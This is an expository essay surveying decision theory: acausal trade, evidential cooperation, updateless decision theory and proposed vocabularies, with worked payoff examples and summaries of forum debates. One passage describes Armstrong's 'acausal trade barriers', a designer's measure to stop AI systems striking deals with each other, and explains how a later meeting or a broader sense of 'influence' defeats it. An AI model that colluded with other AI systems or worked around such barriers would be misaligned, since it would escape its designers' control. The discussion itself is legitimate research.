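With Oesterheld's figures of 100 and 1, the share of agents with other values must exceed about 1%. If each agent could give only twice what it gave up, the share would have to exceed a third. If she were certain that every other agent had her values, she would have nobody to trade with.

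The model also needs a substitute for Nash equilibrium, in which each agent would ignore the others and pursue her own values at home. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about everyone's actions in which each agent does what is best for her *conditional on doing it*. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, but so does every outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for everyone, which leaves far too many possible compromises. To choose among them, Treutlein uses bargaining theory, although agents who practice ECL never bargain. One of his reasons is that ECL has "important parallels" with acausal trade, which he describes as agents using mutual simulations to reach an agreement.

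### Does one idea contain the other?

Oesterheld writes that "acausal trade", as people usually use the term, differs from superrationality because it requires the agents to model each other and doesn't assume that they are similar. A paragraph later, he suggests that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade, in which the agents' knowledge directly implies that their decisions are correlated, so they don't need to model each other.

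In 2024 several supporters of ECL published answers to common questions about it. They said that ECL is typically not the same as acausal trade. In a trade, I help you on condition that you help me, while in ECL my helping you is evidence that you are more likely to help too. A commenter doubted that the two differ. He quoted Oesterheld's remark that superrationality is a special case of acausal trade, though he would have said the reverse.

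He also argued that ECL involves the same kind of circular reasoning as trade. If you resemble another agent in every way except that you are now reasoning about the resemblance and she isn't, your reasoning may itself destroy the correlation. You therefore have to ask whether your conclusion will match the one she reaches by reasoning about you. He suspected that working this out would look much like two traders modeling each other.

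A supporter of ECL replied that she too was confused about the relationship, even after several hours of trying to understand it. Her best account was that ECL uses the correlation between your choice and the other agent's choice, while acausal trade uses the correlation between your choice and the other agent's *prediction* of it. She wasn't sure the difference was fundamental. But she pointed out that you could in principle practice ECL with a rock, if your action were somehow evidence that the rock would fall, whereas you probably couldn't trade with one.

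Part of this dispute is about the word "correlation". In the ordinary sense of the word, Ann's and Ben's choices are correlated in both mechanisms, so trade by prediction is one kind of cooperation through correlation. If "correlation" means only correlation that comes from being alike, trade by prediction is not included. In a similar discussion two years earlier, a researcher who had contrasted "correlation" with "reciprocity" said he should have written "similarity". He thought neither mechanism was a special case of the other.

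The two mechanisms can be told apart without the words "correlation", "trade" and "superrational". If Ben has nothing in common with Ann but predicts her well and helps only those he expects to help him, Ann has a reason to help him that doesn't depend on similarity. If he is instead her exact copy but can't predict anyone, she still has a reason to help, though not because of his predictions. Which mechanism counts as a special case of the other is a matter of definition and doesn't affect anyone's choice.

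Acausal trade and superrationality also differ on whom an agent should help. An acausal trader has no reason to help someone who could never help her. Oesterheld thinks a superrational agent does, because her generosity is also evidence about how agents who can help her will act, including some she can't help in return. The two mechanisms also require different abilities. Oesterheld recommends superrational reasoning to people now, whereas writers usually discuss acausal trade only for superintelligent AIs, which might be able to predict each other.

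The supporter of ECL suggested one more difference, that learning about the other agent is good for trade and bad for ECL. She suspected that this was only because people had different kinds of knowledge in mind, and she seems to have been right. In Oesterheld's example, a postal worker reads the players' postcards and warns one of them, very reliably, that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice is then almost no evidence about theirs, so she loses her evidential reason to cooperate. But Ann would also lose her reason to cooperate if she learned what Ben had already done in response to his prediction. Learning *how* the other agent decides, however, can strengthen either mechanism, if he turns out to be a good predictor or a near copy.

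The commenter's point about circular reasoning also still applies after the change of wording. Neither side has shown how often agents who are only roughly alike stay correlated once they start thinking about the correlation. If they rarely do, ECL may work only among agents who can also model each other, and the two mechanisms would seldom operate separately in practice.

### The next room and the next universe

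In *"Fully" acausal trade* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a different distinction, proposing to call a trade "fully" acausal when the agents have no later interaction. He compares a prisoner's dilemma against a copy in the next room with one against a copy in the next universe. After both have chosen, the player will interact with the copy in the next room but never with the copy in the next universe. Armstrong reports that his simple way of breaking acausal trade works for the next universe but fails for the next room.

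Someone who builds AI systems might want such a countermeasure to stop them from making deals with each other. Armstrong had described one in *Acausal trade barriers* (2015), which changes an agent's goal from how much of something exists to how much of it the agent itself adds. Suppose one machine wants paperclips and another wants staples. If the first values only the paperclips it adds, it gains nothing when the second makes some in another universe, so it has no reason to make staples in return. But if the second machine is in the next room, it can give the first wire to bend into paperclips that do count, which makes the deal worthwhile again. Armstrong may have had a different method in mind in 2019, but this example shows how a later meeting could defeat a countermeasure.

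The method also depends on what "adds" means. If the machine counts everything that depends on the output of its decision procedure, it will count paperclips made by a distant partner who predicted that output, and the trade goes ahead even between universes. To prevent the trade, the designer has to specify causal impact, so the choice between two senses of "influence" would change what the machine does.

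One commenter thought that the next-room case was mostly not acausal, because real future interactions would dominate it. Another preferred to call it "pre-causal acausal trade", since the underlying phenomenon seemed the same, but described this as a "minor terminological quibble". Armstrong's distinction is separate from the one between prediction and similarity, and his own example of acausal trade is a game between copies.

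### Norms, votes and shops

Other writers have extended the term toward everyday life. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, begins with the usual story, in which one civilization simulates another that is simulating it, and the two agree to swap paperclips for animal welfare. He argues that this is a poor way to trade, because written arguments or proofs about each other would take much less computation than nested simulations, and producing something that many civilizations value would be more efficient than looking for a single partner. He adds that civilizations could agree on norms as well as trades.

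Critch expects these norms to be fairly familiar. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a fence or a national border, which one should cross only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. He thinks moral philosophers have long reasoned in roughly this way. He also wanted to reassure people, because he had heard that thinking about acausal trade had damaged some people's mental health, and he blamed dwelling on the worst imaginable trades. He doesn't expect AI systems to discover and follow the norms automatically.

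A reviewer agreed that civilizations would rely more on abstract reasoning than on simulation, but doubted that human morality was a good guide to the result. For example, most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason unknown to us, and so have a norm against them that no human philosopher has thought of. Another reader asked whether Critch was describing exactly the same thing as ECL. Critch's proofs fall under the prediction mechanism, because each civilization reasons about what the other will do. But his norms would apply to a whole population of unknown civilizations, as the compromises in ECL do.

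A 2022 discussion of acausal coordination in daily life used the example of a voter who reasons that people who think as she does will vote if she votes. A commenter objected that almost nobody reasons this way. He said most voters vote because they think of themselves as voters, and he compared them to rocks with the word "Vote" painted on them. He was still inclined to count painted rocks as the simplest case of acausal coordination. The person he was debating disagreed, arguing that two ants in an anthill are merely similar physical systems. She would count a case only if someone had accurately considered what would follow from choosing differently and had acted on it.

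They agreed about how people vote but disagreed about whether to call a resemblance "acausal" when it plays no part in anyone's reasoning. The narrower usage seems better for decision theory, because the broader one would also cover things that make no decisions, such as a painted rock.

A forum post from 2026 uses history to make acausal trade seem less exotic. In its example, you discover that an ancient civilization cared about having apples in particular places and would give to charity in return. You think its descendants probably survive, so you put an apple in the right spot and expect them to give $50 to a charity you like. A commenter replied that much of the appeal comes from assuming that the descendants will check for the apple. If they do, the apple causes the donation, and a follower of CDT would put it there too. If they never check, you need a reason to think the donation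 depends on your choice, and the example doesn't provide one.

Ordinary commerce raises the same problem. Fox suggests that even ordinary trade can be "analyzed acausally", by asking which algorithm would do best across all the environments an agent might face. Another forum writer went further and described trade between fully separated civilizations as an edge case of something people do every day. The comparison has some merit, since a baker bakes before dawn because he predicts that people will buy bread. But paying for the bread causes his customers to get it, which is why CDT recommends buying it. Someone who argues from shops and elections to cooperation with distant civilizations still has to show that a choice can be a reason to expect help it doesn't cause, which causal theorists don't accept even though they agree that buying bread is rational.

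## How "updateless" split into several ideas, 2016 to 2026

In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent pays $100 even though she could have won the prize only if the coin had landed the other way. By 2010, people used "updateless" for three things: not conditioning on observations, choosing a whole policy, and treating that choice as a logical fact.

The meaning of "updateless" then split again. In 2016 researchers published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving those probabilities the longer a computer runs. Soon afterwards, a researcher set out to make "a logically updateless version" of Dai's theory in a forum post, *Universal Inductors*. By March 2025 Demski and two colleagues were studying "several versions of updateless decision theory".

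### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Vladimir Nesov had raised the main difficulty by September 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. In his version of the problem, the predictor looks up the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives her $10,000, provided she would have paid had it been even. An agent who has not worked out the digit, and thinks odd and even equally likely, expects to gain $4,950 on average from being someone who pays, the same as with the coin. The digit is in fact 8, so the predictor asks for the money, but she can now calculate the digit for herself before deciding.

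Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes these theories as meant for problems where the agent's payoff may depend on what she would do given any sense input, including inputs she never receives. But a digit she calculates is not a sense input. An agent can be updateless about observations (empirical updatelessness) and still let her calculations change her probabilities. If her calculations don't change them either, she is also logically updateless.

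| She keeps her original probabilities despite | A coin goes against her | A digit she has calculated goes against her |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | refuse | refuse |
| what she observes | pay | refuse |
| what she observes and what she calculates | pay | pay |

Dai's own theory belongs in the middle row. In a 2026 comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he noted that UDT1 and its revisions update on logical facts, and that UDT2, his later attempt to change this, was not very satisfying.

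One problem is that the predictor's question may have no answer. For a coin, he can run the agent's program on the input "heads", but for a digit that is really odd, he has to find out what she would do if it were even. Nesov's predictor edits her program to reverse the result of the test "is this digit odd?" and runs the rest. A commenter, evidently Dai, objected that nothing objective determines what someone would do if a digit of pi were different, or if 1 were an even number, so the result depends on how the predictor edits the code. If the predictor only asks what she would do on being *told* that the digit is even, the question has an objective answer. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* similarly concluded that it makes no sense to ask what an agent would do after verifying that an odd digit is even, because an agent who checks the digit will find that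 it is odd.

Even a well-posed version has a drawback. According to that post, an agent who bets on digits of pi and would never want to rewrite her own decision rule seems to need a fixed set of logical probabilities. She would have to keep paying even when the fact looked as obvious to her as 2 + 2 = 4. Someone who pays after a coin toss can reasonably object to paying in that case.

Researchers who tried to build logically updateless agents found that their designs could easily turn out not to be logically updateless. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that may take $5 or $10. The agent knows the value of a bit that the predictor does not know. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward as long as the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. An agent that has learned that the bit is 0 takes the $10. *A failed attempt at updatelessness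 using universal inductors* describes a design that was updateless about which logical theory holds, but not about the results of computations. The difference matters for the digit of pi, because the usual theories of arithmetic all imply that it is 8. An agent who is undecided only among those theories will therefore still refuse to pay.

### Who gets the money

By May 2018, Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* had drawn a different distinction, based on who gains when an agent reasons from an earlier standpoint.

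His example of what he calls all-upside updatelessness is Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent faces Newcomb's two boxes, but she has a bigger computer than the predictor and can work out his forecast. If she does, and then treats the forecast as a known fact, she will take both boxes whatever it is. The predictor cannot run her whole program, but he can deduce this, so he leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000. If she instead chooses from the standpoint she had before working out the forecast, she takes only the opaque box. He can foresee that too, so she gets $1,000,000. The agent who makes the decision gets the gain, in the situation she is actually in.

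In counterfactual mugging, which Demski calls mixed-upside, the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in. The case for paying depends on her earlier probabilities. If she could lose $100 or win $10,000, a policy of paying is worthwhile only if she gave the winning side of the coin a probability above 1/101. In an all-upside case, which Demski later described as "updatelessness without uncertainty", the agent doesn't have to weigh these probabilities. The variant in which the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands also seems to be all-upside, since someone who always pays ends up richer either way.

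One commenter thought that the gains go to other possible selves in both cases, but that the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor, unlike the one in counterfactual mugging, can make her present situation impossible by choosing differently. Demski largely accepted this and replied that in all-upside cases the agent rules out possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, whereas in mixed-upside cases she takes a gamble.

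An agent can accept all-upside reasoning and reject the other kind. Demski mentions an earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, that did this, and he thinks a natural theory is unlikely to do the reverse. The argument that updateless agents end up richer therefore directly supports updatelessness only in all-upside cases. In counterfactual mugging, the disagreement over whether the agent should give any weight to a self who would have won is mostly about values, since people can agree about the coin, the predictor and every payoff and still disagree about that.

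Another commenter objected that an agent who could rewrite herself before the toss would choose to pay, so there was no point in studying theories that refuse. Demski did not dispute that she would choose to pay. But the objection assumes that an agent should never want to change her own decision rule, and he suspected that this standard might be impossible to meet once she is uncertain about mathematics.

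### How much to work out before choosing

In another of Demski's examples, the predictor's "coin" is whether a large, random-looking number is prime. The agent should know enough to understand the problem, but not whether the number is prime. Demski saw no clear line between too much knowledge and too little.

A numerical example shows how much depends on where she draws the line. Suppose the number has 100 digits. The predictor asks her for $100 if it is not prime, and gives her $10,000 if it is prime and she would have paid if it were not.

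| What she has worked out | Chance that the number is prime | Value of being someone who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it has 100 digits | about 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| That it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | about 1 in 92 | +$10 |
| That it is not prime | 0 | −$100 |

The gamble looks bad before any calculation, good after a glance at the last digit, and bad again after a full calculation. An agent who judges from her "prior" has to choose one of these three states of knowledge, and the instruction to be updateless doesn't specify which.

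*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) suggests running a logical inductor for a short time and using its early probabilities to choose a policy for responding to whatever a longer run discovers. This makes the agent partially updateless. She updates on everything she learns before some cutoff, and afterwards uses new knowledge only as her policy directs. She might pay in Nesov's case, because she had not reached the 10,000th digit by the cutoff, but refuse if the "coin" is whether 2 + 2 = 4. A fully updateless agent would have to treat the two cases alike. The post says that the method handles several problems but is unlikely to give the insight one wants from a real solution.

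A short run also leaves the agent unsure how hard the remaining questions are. A commenter on Demski's post worked through a version with proof search and found that an agent too weak to settle the "coin" is also too weak to prove that settling it is hard. As far as the agent can tell, the answer might be one step away, so it can't work out what refusing would lead to. Demski replied that the agent might guess from experience that such questions are hard. The commenter thought this could work, but Demski pointed out that a policy chosen from very early probabilities could be terrible.

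The forum post *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* argues that designers should build agents that keep updating at least until the agents know more than we do. It reasons that an agent that became updateless earlier, while assigning some probability to every mathematically possible universe, would accept losses in our universe (a "tax") to benefit other universes that its designers already know are not ours. The post also advises anyone who wants to become updateless themselves to start from a recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they currently know.

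This argument combines a prediction with a value judgment. The prediction, which experience could in principle confirm or refute, is that agents that stop updating too soon will lose out to others. The value judgment is that "we only care about this universe". It would still count against an early updateless agent that succeeded, because the agent would spend our resources on worlds we don't care about. The post also sums up updatelessness as "basically acausal bargaining", which stretches the meaning of "acausal" again. Here the other party is a possibility that didn't come about, whereas Ann's partner Ben is real even if she never meets him.

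### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An agent can also fix her policy before she has thought of all the possibilities. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what she should do when a new one occurs to her. They worry that early AI systems might rush into commitments without having thought of, for example, another party's idea of a fair deal.

Their main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can dare (drive straight) or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first and knows how she will respond. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. If she would dare whatever he did, he foresees this and swerves, but if she would swerve when he dares, he dares. So Alice plans to dare no matter what, and expects to get 0.

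Then the predictor dares. It now occurs to Alice that he might be "crazy", meaning that he dares no matter what she would do. If she is closed-mindedly updateless, she ignores the new idea and drives on. If she is open-mindedly updateless, she asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. Suppose she thinks she should have considered the two types equally likely.

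| Her response when he dares | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She swerves. In general, if p is the probability she should have assigned to a crazy predictor, daring is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves when p is above 1/10.

This differs from ordinary updating. Suppose the open-minded agent decides that p should have been 1/20. Daring is then worth −0.5 at the outset, which beats −1, so she dares. An agent who updates sees that the predictor is already daring, takes that as settled, and swerves to avoid the crash. A normal predictor would have swerved, so the open-minded agent is certainly facing a crazy one, and she crashes. As in MacAskill's bomb case, her policy is the best one by her earlier probabilities, but she is in one of the rare situations where it turns out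 badly.

Macé and colleagues define two properties one might want an open-minded agent to have. She is *ex-ante optimal* if, each time she becomes aware of something new, she switches to the best policy still open to her, judged from the starting point with the probabilities she now thinks she should have had. She is *exploitable* if an adversary's best move can be to make her aware of something, so that her new policy does worse against that adversary than her old one would have. When p is 1/2, Alice cannot be both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable. Ex-ante optimality requires her to swerve. A normal predictor foresees this and dares, just to make her aware that the predictor might be crazy, and she gets −1 where a stubborn Alice would have got 0. To be unexploitable she has to dare, which loses her 5 on average.

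They prefer the ex-ante optimal version and think the other version puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. That seems right at these payoffs, because under the other version Alice would accept an even chance of a crash to avoid a loss of 1. But the choice depends on p, and they leave open how an agent should decide what her probabilities ought to have been.

The meaning of "open-minded" soon shifted too. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) starts with a predictor who comes back a week after a counterfactual mugging and asks for money again, based on the same coin toss. The agent's original probabilities are still 50–50, so by the same calculation she should pay again, and presumably every week after that. This is a good reason to want a way to revise a fixed prior, but it involves no new possibility, since she knew all along that the coin could land either way.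 A commenter who had worked on the original idea explained that it covered only revisions that come from becoming aware of new possibilities or from reflecting on the principles for setting a prior. People who say they favor open-minded updatelessness may therefore have different revisions in mind.

### Two agents who commit early

In 2024 Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, published a forum post disputing the idea that superintelligent AI systems would avoid conflict just by being updateless. He argued that an updateless agent faces a trade-off, because letting its actions depend on what it learns can help it respond well to new information, but others who foresee its response can take advantage of it.

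His argument also uses Chicken, this time between two agents who can each learn about the other. Suppose that both have Alice's payoffs and that each, before thinking much about the other, is 95% sure the other will notice a commitment and give way. If an agent commits to daring, she expects 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5. If she waits and gives way when necessary, she expects the other to exploit this by daring, which leaves her with −1. So she commits at once. Her opponent reasons the same way, and they crash. Soto wrote that an agent in this position is scared to think further, because she might learn that her opponent has already committed and would then want to back down.

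Yudkowsky replied that he did not recognize this as updatelessness. In his view, an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because she handles what she learns by "reacting to new information the way your past self would want", and this stops the information from harming her. Soto agreed completely and conceded that he had perhaps caricatured updateless agents unfairly in a couple of places. But he said his argument had assumed the correct sense all along, in which the agent may learn whatever she likes and the trade-off is in whether she lets her action depend on it.

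To check this, suppose both agents can learn everything at no cost. Each chooses between two policies, "dare whatever I learn" and "swerve if I learn that the other has committed to daring". By each agent's original probabilities, the first is still worth −0.5 and the second −1. Both therefore choose the first, learn about each other's commitment with perfect accuracy, and crash anyway. Soto's argument still holds after the correction, except for the fear of learning. On that point, he and Yudkowsky were disagreeing about what "updateless" means.

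Soto's crash requires agents who are alike in their overconfidence but don't treat their choices as linked. If they were exact copies and knew it, each would see that if she commits, the other does too, and neither would expect −0.5. If each thought the other more than 10% likely to have committed in the same way, she would choose the policy that gives way. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid such situations, and Soto had not seen a convincing argument that their starting beliefs would be compatible. This part of the dispute is about what beliefs such systems would actually have when they choose their policies.

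Readers suggested several solutions. One proposed that an agent who learns her opponent has committed to daring should sometimes dare too, just often enough to make him regret committing. If they had tossed a coin to decide who swerves, his expected payoff would have been −0.5, so she has to dare more than 5% of the time. Soto asked why she would want to dare once she knows he won't swerve, and what would stop him from committing to punish anyone whose idea of fairness differed from his.

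Another reader preferred to be updateless about observations but not about calculations, so that nobody ever has a reason to avoid thinking. In Soto's game, such an agent swerves when she works out that her opponent has committed. This avoids a crash but means she always loses to a committed opponent, and the reader was willing to accept some of these losses. Soto doubted that observations and calculations can be sharply separated, and thought that other agents might still gain an advantage by ignoring their calculations.

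Another reader doubted that updateless agents could race to commit at all, because an agent who works out her decision is only discovering what it was always going to be. Soto answered that neither agent knows the result beforehand, and that one can still go first in "logical time" by settling her decision after less thought. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists this among the open problems and adds that it is not clear how to make the most obvious version of logical updatelessness work. Another participant thought the problem came from games between several agents, whatever decision theory they follow. Soto mostly agreed. He had claimed that updatelessness does not remove the problem, and he expected that practical measures could still reduce it a great deal.

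### Do the other possibilities have to be real?

An agent who pays in counterfactual mugging acts for the sake of a possibility that she knows did not happen. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that this makes sense only given some unusual view of what exists. Its example is a case like Schwarz's, in which a near-perfect predictor blackmails only people he expects to pay. He has already threatened you, and you have made no commitment to refuse because you have never thought about blackmail before, but FDT still recommends refusing.

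The post offers three ways to make sense of this. There may be other branches of reality, where your refusal prevents the threat. There may be only one reality, and your refusal makes it impossible for him to have threatened you, so something else happened. Or you may be the abstract computation that decides, and not only the person who received the threat. The post describes such views as attractive but argues that supporters of FDT should state them openly, because they are what the two sides really disagree about.

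Dai replied that his 2009 post had been open about this. He had proposed as a default that all mathematical structures might exist physically, but had also allowed that we might simply have preferences about those structures, "in which case there is no need for them to exist 'physically'". On that option, an agent can pay for the sake of a world she thinks is not real, because she cares how things go in it. The author he was answering calls this a formal trick, since nobody would care about something they did not at some level believe was real. That may be true of most people, but it is a claim about what people can value.

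The reality of other branches isn't enough to give her a reason to pay, either. When three people shared the roles in the coin toss, Clare knew that Bob existed but kept her dollar because she didn't care about him. Someone could likewise believe that every branch is real and care only about her own. In counterfactual mugging, the existence of other worlds may influence how an agent feels about them, but her decision depends on the weight she gives them.

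The post's second suggestion, that refusing makes the present situation impossible, does not depend on caring about another world. An agent who supposes that her procedure outputs "refuse" gives up her belief that she has been threatened, much as the hitchhiker in Soares's account gives up her belief that she is in town. This is a disagreement about the supposition rule. One critic pointed out that a causal theorist in a deterministic world also considers acts she will not perform, and that nobody calls this metaphysics. The post's author answered that a causal theorist never imagines making her own present situation impossible. They agree about what an agent has to imagine under each theory, so their dispute over whether to call it "metaphysics" is about the meaning of the word.

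Another critic compared refusing blackmail to poker, where good players sometimes roll dice to decide whether to fold, and follow the result without worrying about other worlds. The comparison doesn't quite work, because in a Nash equilibrium a player leaves a choice to the dice only when the options are equally good for her, given how her opponent plays. She loses nothing on average by folding, while someone who refuses the blackmailer expects to be worse off than if she had paid.

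Dai thought that belief in other worlds fits empirical updatelessness well. If every possible world exists, an agent has little reason to ignore the ones she doesn't observe. The belief doesn't support logical updatelessness in the same way, because it seems to make no sense to suppose that impossible worlds exist too, such as one in which the 10,000th digit of pi is odd. The post suggested treating a calculation as one more observation, since an agent who has calculated that the digit is even might be mistaken. (Its author later withdrew some of his wording.) But at Nesov's stakes, this gives her a reason to pay only if she thinks the chance of a mistake is more than about 1%. After checking the digit a few times, she will be surer than that and keep her $100, whereas a logically updateless agent would still pay.

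## Proposals for a clearer vocabulary and what they would change

The word "updateless" doesn't specify whether an agent disregards its calculations as well as its observations, or whether it chooses acts or policies. Names such as "FDT" are incomplete in similar ways. Several writers have therefore suggested describing a decision theory by answering a short list of questions about it, but they disagree about which questions to include.

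### A box, a cube and a table

Paul Christiano proposed the simplest scheme in the interview where he called the dispute over updatelessness largely semantic. He preferred a box with two axes, one for whether a theory is causal or evidential and one for whether its agent updates, to a spectrum running from CDT through EDT to UDT. Unlike a spectrum, the box can show that Yudkowsky agrees with the causal theorists on one axis and disagrees with them on the other.

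Carlsmith used a similar box in a 2021 conversation, which Bensinger published that year as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Carlsmith had been treating FDT as roughly "updateless CDT". Garrabrant replied that the box lacked a third axis, which would make it a cube. This axis is whether an agent thinks of herself as a physical object or as an algorithm that may run in several places. He thought FDT was mainly about this third axis.

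Demski wanted the new axis to have three positions: an agent might evaluate an action for one body, an action for every instance of herself at once, or a policy for every instance. An agent who evaluates only actions for all her instances can handle Newcomb's problem but may struggle with the transparent-box version, where the predictor responds to what she *would* do on seeing a full box.

The participants then disagreed about where FDT belongs in the cube, which did not settle the question, though they could use it to see exactly where they differed. Demski thought FDT might or might not be updateless, and that the version that updates is basically TDT. Bensinger did not count TDT as a form of FDT. He took FDT to be algorithmic and updateless, and neutral on whether to condition or intervene, though he conceded that the 2017 paper had not made this neutrality clear.

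Two years earlier, the forum writer riceissa (2019), in *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, had tried a different set of axes, after reading the main papers and still not knowing how UDT differed from FDT. These axes are whether an agent ranks actions, policies or whole algorithms; whether she updates; and whether her "if" is causal, conditional or logical. LDT is "unspecified" on the first two. The comparison also gives, for each pair of theories, a problem in which they choose differently. Four of the entries are enough to separate five theories:

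| Theories | A problem that separates them |
|---|---|
| UDT1.1 and UDT1 | two copies that must give different answers |
| UDT1 and TDT | counterfactual mugging |
| TDT and EDT | Parfit's hitchhiker |
| EDT and CDT | Newcomb's problem |

UDT1 and the main rule in the FDT paper share a place in this scheme because riceissa knew of no problem in which they differ. But the label "logical" covers both Dai's conditioning and the graphs that Yudkowsky and Soares use. Demski's comment on the comparison suggests distinguishing these two approaches by asking separately whether a theory is causal or evidential and whether it is logical. He also warned that the familiar names refer to clusters of theories, each of which people could formalize in many ways.

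### Three questions

A long forum post from July 2026 offers the most detailed scheme. Its author had asked forum readers how an agent should evaluate a gamble, and many had replied by recommending FDT or updatelessness, which answer other questions. The post separates three:

- How good is an option, once the agent knows its possible outcomes and their probabilities?
- Which probabilities should she use for each option? (This is the choice of a supposition rule.)
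- How should the choices she makes before learning something fit with those she makes afterward?

The division has precedents. The FDT paper quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who wrote in 1999 that rival decision theories need not be rival theories of value, because they may differ only about the standpoint from which to evaluate acts. Joyce also showed that CDT and EDT can share one expected-utility formula with different supposition rules. Buchak's survey of decision theory draws several of the same distinctions. The July post adds a systematic attempt to work out which answers are compatible.

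Forum writers have mostly assumed that expected utility answers the question about scoring, although Dai called it a "temporary placeholder" for mathematical uncertainty in a 2009 post. Buchak has proposed an alternative, risk-weighted expected utility. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, she adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is her probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is cautious, because she gives less weight to improvements she is not sure of getting.

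The July post applies this to counterfactual mugging. Suppose the prize is Z dollars instead of $10,000, and three updateless agents each evaluate the policy of paying $100 if the coin lands heads.

| How the agent scores the policy | She pays if | At Z = $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money | Z > $100 | pays |
| Expected logarithm of her wealth, starting with $1,000 | Z > $111.11 | pays |
| Risk weighting with r(p) = p² | Z > $300 | refuses |

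For the cautious agent, paying is worth −100 + ¼ × (Z + 100), which is −$12.50 when Z is $250. The three agents agree about the coin and the predictor, and none of them updates on the coin. So "updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging" holds only under some assumption about scoring, though all three pay when Z is the usual $10,000.

Scoring matters less in Newcomb's problem. If the cautious agent supposes different outputs of her procedure, taking one box is worth 0.99² × $1,000,000 = $980,100, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01² × $1,000,000 = $1,100. She would prefer both boxes only if r(0.99) and r(0.01) differed by less than 0.001. If she intervenes on her act instead, she takes both boxes whatever her attitude to risk, because doing so gets her $1,000 more in every state.

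### Naive, sophisticated, resolute and updateless agents

For the question about timing, the post uses terms partly from economics and philosophy. An example with the same cautious agent shows how the terms differ. She is about to see a coin toss that will pay her $10,000 on tails and $3,000 on heads. Before the toss, she can pay $1 to replace the $3,000 with an 80% chance of $4,500. If she does and the coin lands heads, she can pay another $1 to change back.

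Before the toss, keeping the $3,000 is worth 3,000 + ¼ × 7,000 = 4,750 to her. Buying the gamble is worth 0.9² × 4,500 + ¼ × 5,500 = 5,020, less the $1 fee. But once the coin lands heads, the gamble is worth only 0.8² × 4,500 = 2,880, so she would rather have the $3,000. An agent who maximized expected money would prefer the gamble both before and after the toss.

A *naive* agent decides afresh at each stage and does not foresee her change of mind. She pays twice and ends up with what she had at the start, minus $2 on heads or $1 on tails. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what she will want later and takes it into account, an idea that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz. She sees that she would later give up the gamble, so she doesn't buy it.

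A *resolute* agent, in the philosopher Edward McClennen's term, updates her beliefs but carries out the plan she made. She buys the gamble and keeps it, even though after heads she would prefer the $3,000. An *updateless* agent also buys and keeps the gamble, but she does so because she judges whole policies from the standpoint before the toss. The two can act differently when they have had no chance to make a plan. If they first hear of counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed heads, the resolute agent keeps her $100 because she has no earlier plan to carry out, while the updateless agent pays because that policy would have been best before the toss.

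| | Buys the gamble | Changes back after heads | Counterfactual mugging, first heard of after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | yes | yes | refuses |
| Sophisticated | no | has nothing to change back | refuses |
| Resolute | yes | no | refuses |
| Updateless | yes | no | pays |

These terms can also be used inconsistently. The post calls Ulysses resolute because he had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens. By the post's own definitions he seems sophisticated, since he predicted that he would abandon his plan and arranged for ropes to stop him, which a resolute person would not have needed.

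### Why the answers constrain each other

The cautious agent loses money for certain if she is naive, but not if she is resolute. The post's author concludes that nobody can say whether a way of scoring gambles is coherent without also saying how the agent handles her plans. A theorem in the post makes part of this precise. It assumes that

- the agent foresees every offer she might receive, and there are finitely many of them;
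- she ranks complete plans by a rule that prefers one plan to another whenever it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one;
- refusing every offer is among the plans she considers; and
- she picks a best plan and carries it out.

The offers then cannot leave her worse off in every state than refusing them all would have. Her rule would have ranked refusing them all above any plan with that result, so she would not have picked such a plan.

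The author warns that the appendix with the formal statements is unverified and that AI generated much of it. AI also wrote most of the post's footnotes. The warning matters little for this theorem, because anyone can check the argument. The theorem's assumptions are a more serious limit, since someone might still exploit the agent with an offer she did not foresee. The author also accepts that the theorem doesn't settle cases with predictors. If the states in Newcomb's problem are the possible contents of the opaque box, taking both boxes does better in every state, so an agent who ranks plans this way takes both.

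An older theorem goes in the other direction, deriving a conclusion about scoring from a demand about timing. The demand is that agents treat a decision the same way whether it comes alone or as part of a larger problem. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that agents who do this across a wide enough range of problems, and who satisfy a technical continuity condition, must rank options by expected utility. The resolute agent does not meet this demand, because she would take the $3,000 if she faced only the choice after heads. Anyone who pays in counterfactual mugging also fails it, since nobody would hand over the $100 without the story about tails. Hammond's theorem does not cover predictors, but supporters of UDT could hardly use his demand to justify their reliance on expected utility.

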